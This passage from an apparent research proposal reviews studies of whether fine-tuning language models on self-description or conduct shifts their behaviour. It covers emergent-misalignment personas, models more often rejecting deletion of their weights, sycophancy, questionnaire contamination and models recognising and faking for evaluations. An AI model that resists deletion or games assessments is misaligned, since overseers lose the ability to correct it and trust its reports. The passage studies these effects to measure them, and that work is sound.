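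More recent work found that training on words does affect actions. Wu and colleagues trained ten models on first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held a particular belief about themselves. After training on the reactions of someone who feels incapable, models often replied "I don't know" to factual questions that they had got right before. Their rate of doing so was roughly three to six times that of models given the opposite belief. Training on Hao and Ho's dialogues also affected choices. Models that had learned to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and 72 of 75 comparisons of this kind went in the predicted direction. However, the proposals were hypothetical, so the answers may be closer to self-description than to conduct.

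The studies may disagree because their training differed in coherence. Xu and colleagues reversed each model's initial answers, and the reversed answers need not describe any recognisable character. Wu and colleagues used one belief at a time, and the effect weakened when they added a second.

The copy trained only on self-description may start to behave as it describes itself. If it does, a high score from that copy would be an accurate report. The study would still work, because its conclusions depend on how each copy is measured to behave, not on what it was trained to do.

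Evidence on conduct training is mixed too. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned mostly from actions, such as staying in bed, and began to describe themselves in matching negative terms. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted both questionnaire scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism and the models' moral decisions. But in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of a Qwen model on different kinds of harmful example, asked each whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one, and found that self-description sometimes doesn't change with behavior.

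| Training examples | Chose the harmful description | Gave a harmful reply at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96 to 100% | 87 to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The lower three copies behaved badly but still identified with the well-behaved system. On other questions about themselves, they admitted to somewhat more harm than the original model, so their self-description had shifted a little. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the conduct-only copy, but it covers harm rather than everyday virtue, and the replies were judged by a language model, not people.

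Weckauff and colleagues also trained some copies to claim consciousness, either before or after the harmful examples. Copies trained on these claims beforehand attributed more harm to themselves, though their behaviour hardly changed, whereas training on the claims afterwards reduced both self-attributed harm and harmful behaviour. The copy trained on both kinds of example should see them mixed together so that the order doesn't affect the result.

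Other researchers have combined parts of the measurement without training any models. Contreras used model-specific items, fresh conversations and human readers, but only one test situation. Okada and colleagues compared honest answers with instructed faking and knew each persona's true profile, but they did not measure behavior.

### Threats and remedies

Language models cost little to use as judges, but they may share the tested model's idea of a good assistant, and adding more of them doesn't solve this. When Yost and colleagues had people and two language models rate invented police officers, the models' agreement with each other was .87, where 1 is perfect, but one model's agreement with the people was only .55. Human ratings and plain counts should therefore decide the result, with language models used only where they have matched people on a sample from every copy. A warm reply can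 charm human raters, so they need to know the facts of each case, including where the inserted error is.

Scores that start near the maximum can hide an effect of training. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models almost universally rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent. If the copy trained on neither already scored 95 out of 100, no training could add more than 5 points. A pilot should find items on which that copy scores near the middle, and pairs of equally flattering statements can replace items on which its scores stay too high. The tasks have the same problem. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, one small model gave in to users every time, whatever its persona, so its conduct could not get worse.

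Models may also know the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known inventories and found that they could recall items, understand the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The new items should therefore stay unpublished until the study is over. The researchers should also check them against the fine-tuning data, as Wu and colleagues did with their 576 test replies. None of those replies appeared word for word in the training text, and 1.7 per cent shared a five-word sequence with it.

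A harder problem is that a model may recognise both situations as tests. A model that always suspects a test would fake in both, and its scores would look like those of a model with a trained self-description. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a sceptical character, played by a language model, that called a series of scenarios a "lightning round" and grew more suspicious as the conversation went on. Asking one item per conversation should help. Suspicion may also differ between copies, so researchers need to measure it in each.

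*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides a scale for this, from 0 for no sign that the model thinks it is being tested to 3 for reasoning that openly adjusts the answer for an evaluator. A 3 would be the most direct evidence of faking the study could produce. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so the measured rate of suspicion is a minimum. If the model suspects a test equally often in both situations, similar impression management scores don't count against faking.

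The copies may also not fake at all, because nothing in their training rewards fooling an evaluator. Researchers should therefore instruct another copy to make the best possible impression whenever it seems to be under assessment. If its score doesn't rise in the assessment, the study can't detect faking, and finding none in the other copies would be weak evidence that they don't fake.

Finally, results from a small fine-tuned copy may not hold for a commercial assistant. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites research in which training models to claim consciousness changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 more than those of two open models. The study should therefore use several base models. Researchers can also give commercial assistants the same scale in both situations and measure their conduct, which would show whether an assistant exaggerates and whether it does so more under assessment. To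 test whether an assistant's claims depend on its conduct, its developer could train a private copy to admit fewer of its mistakes and check whether the score falls.
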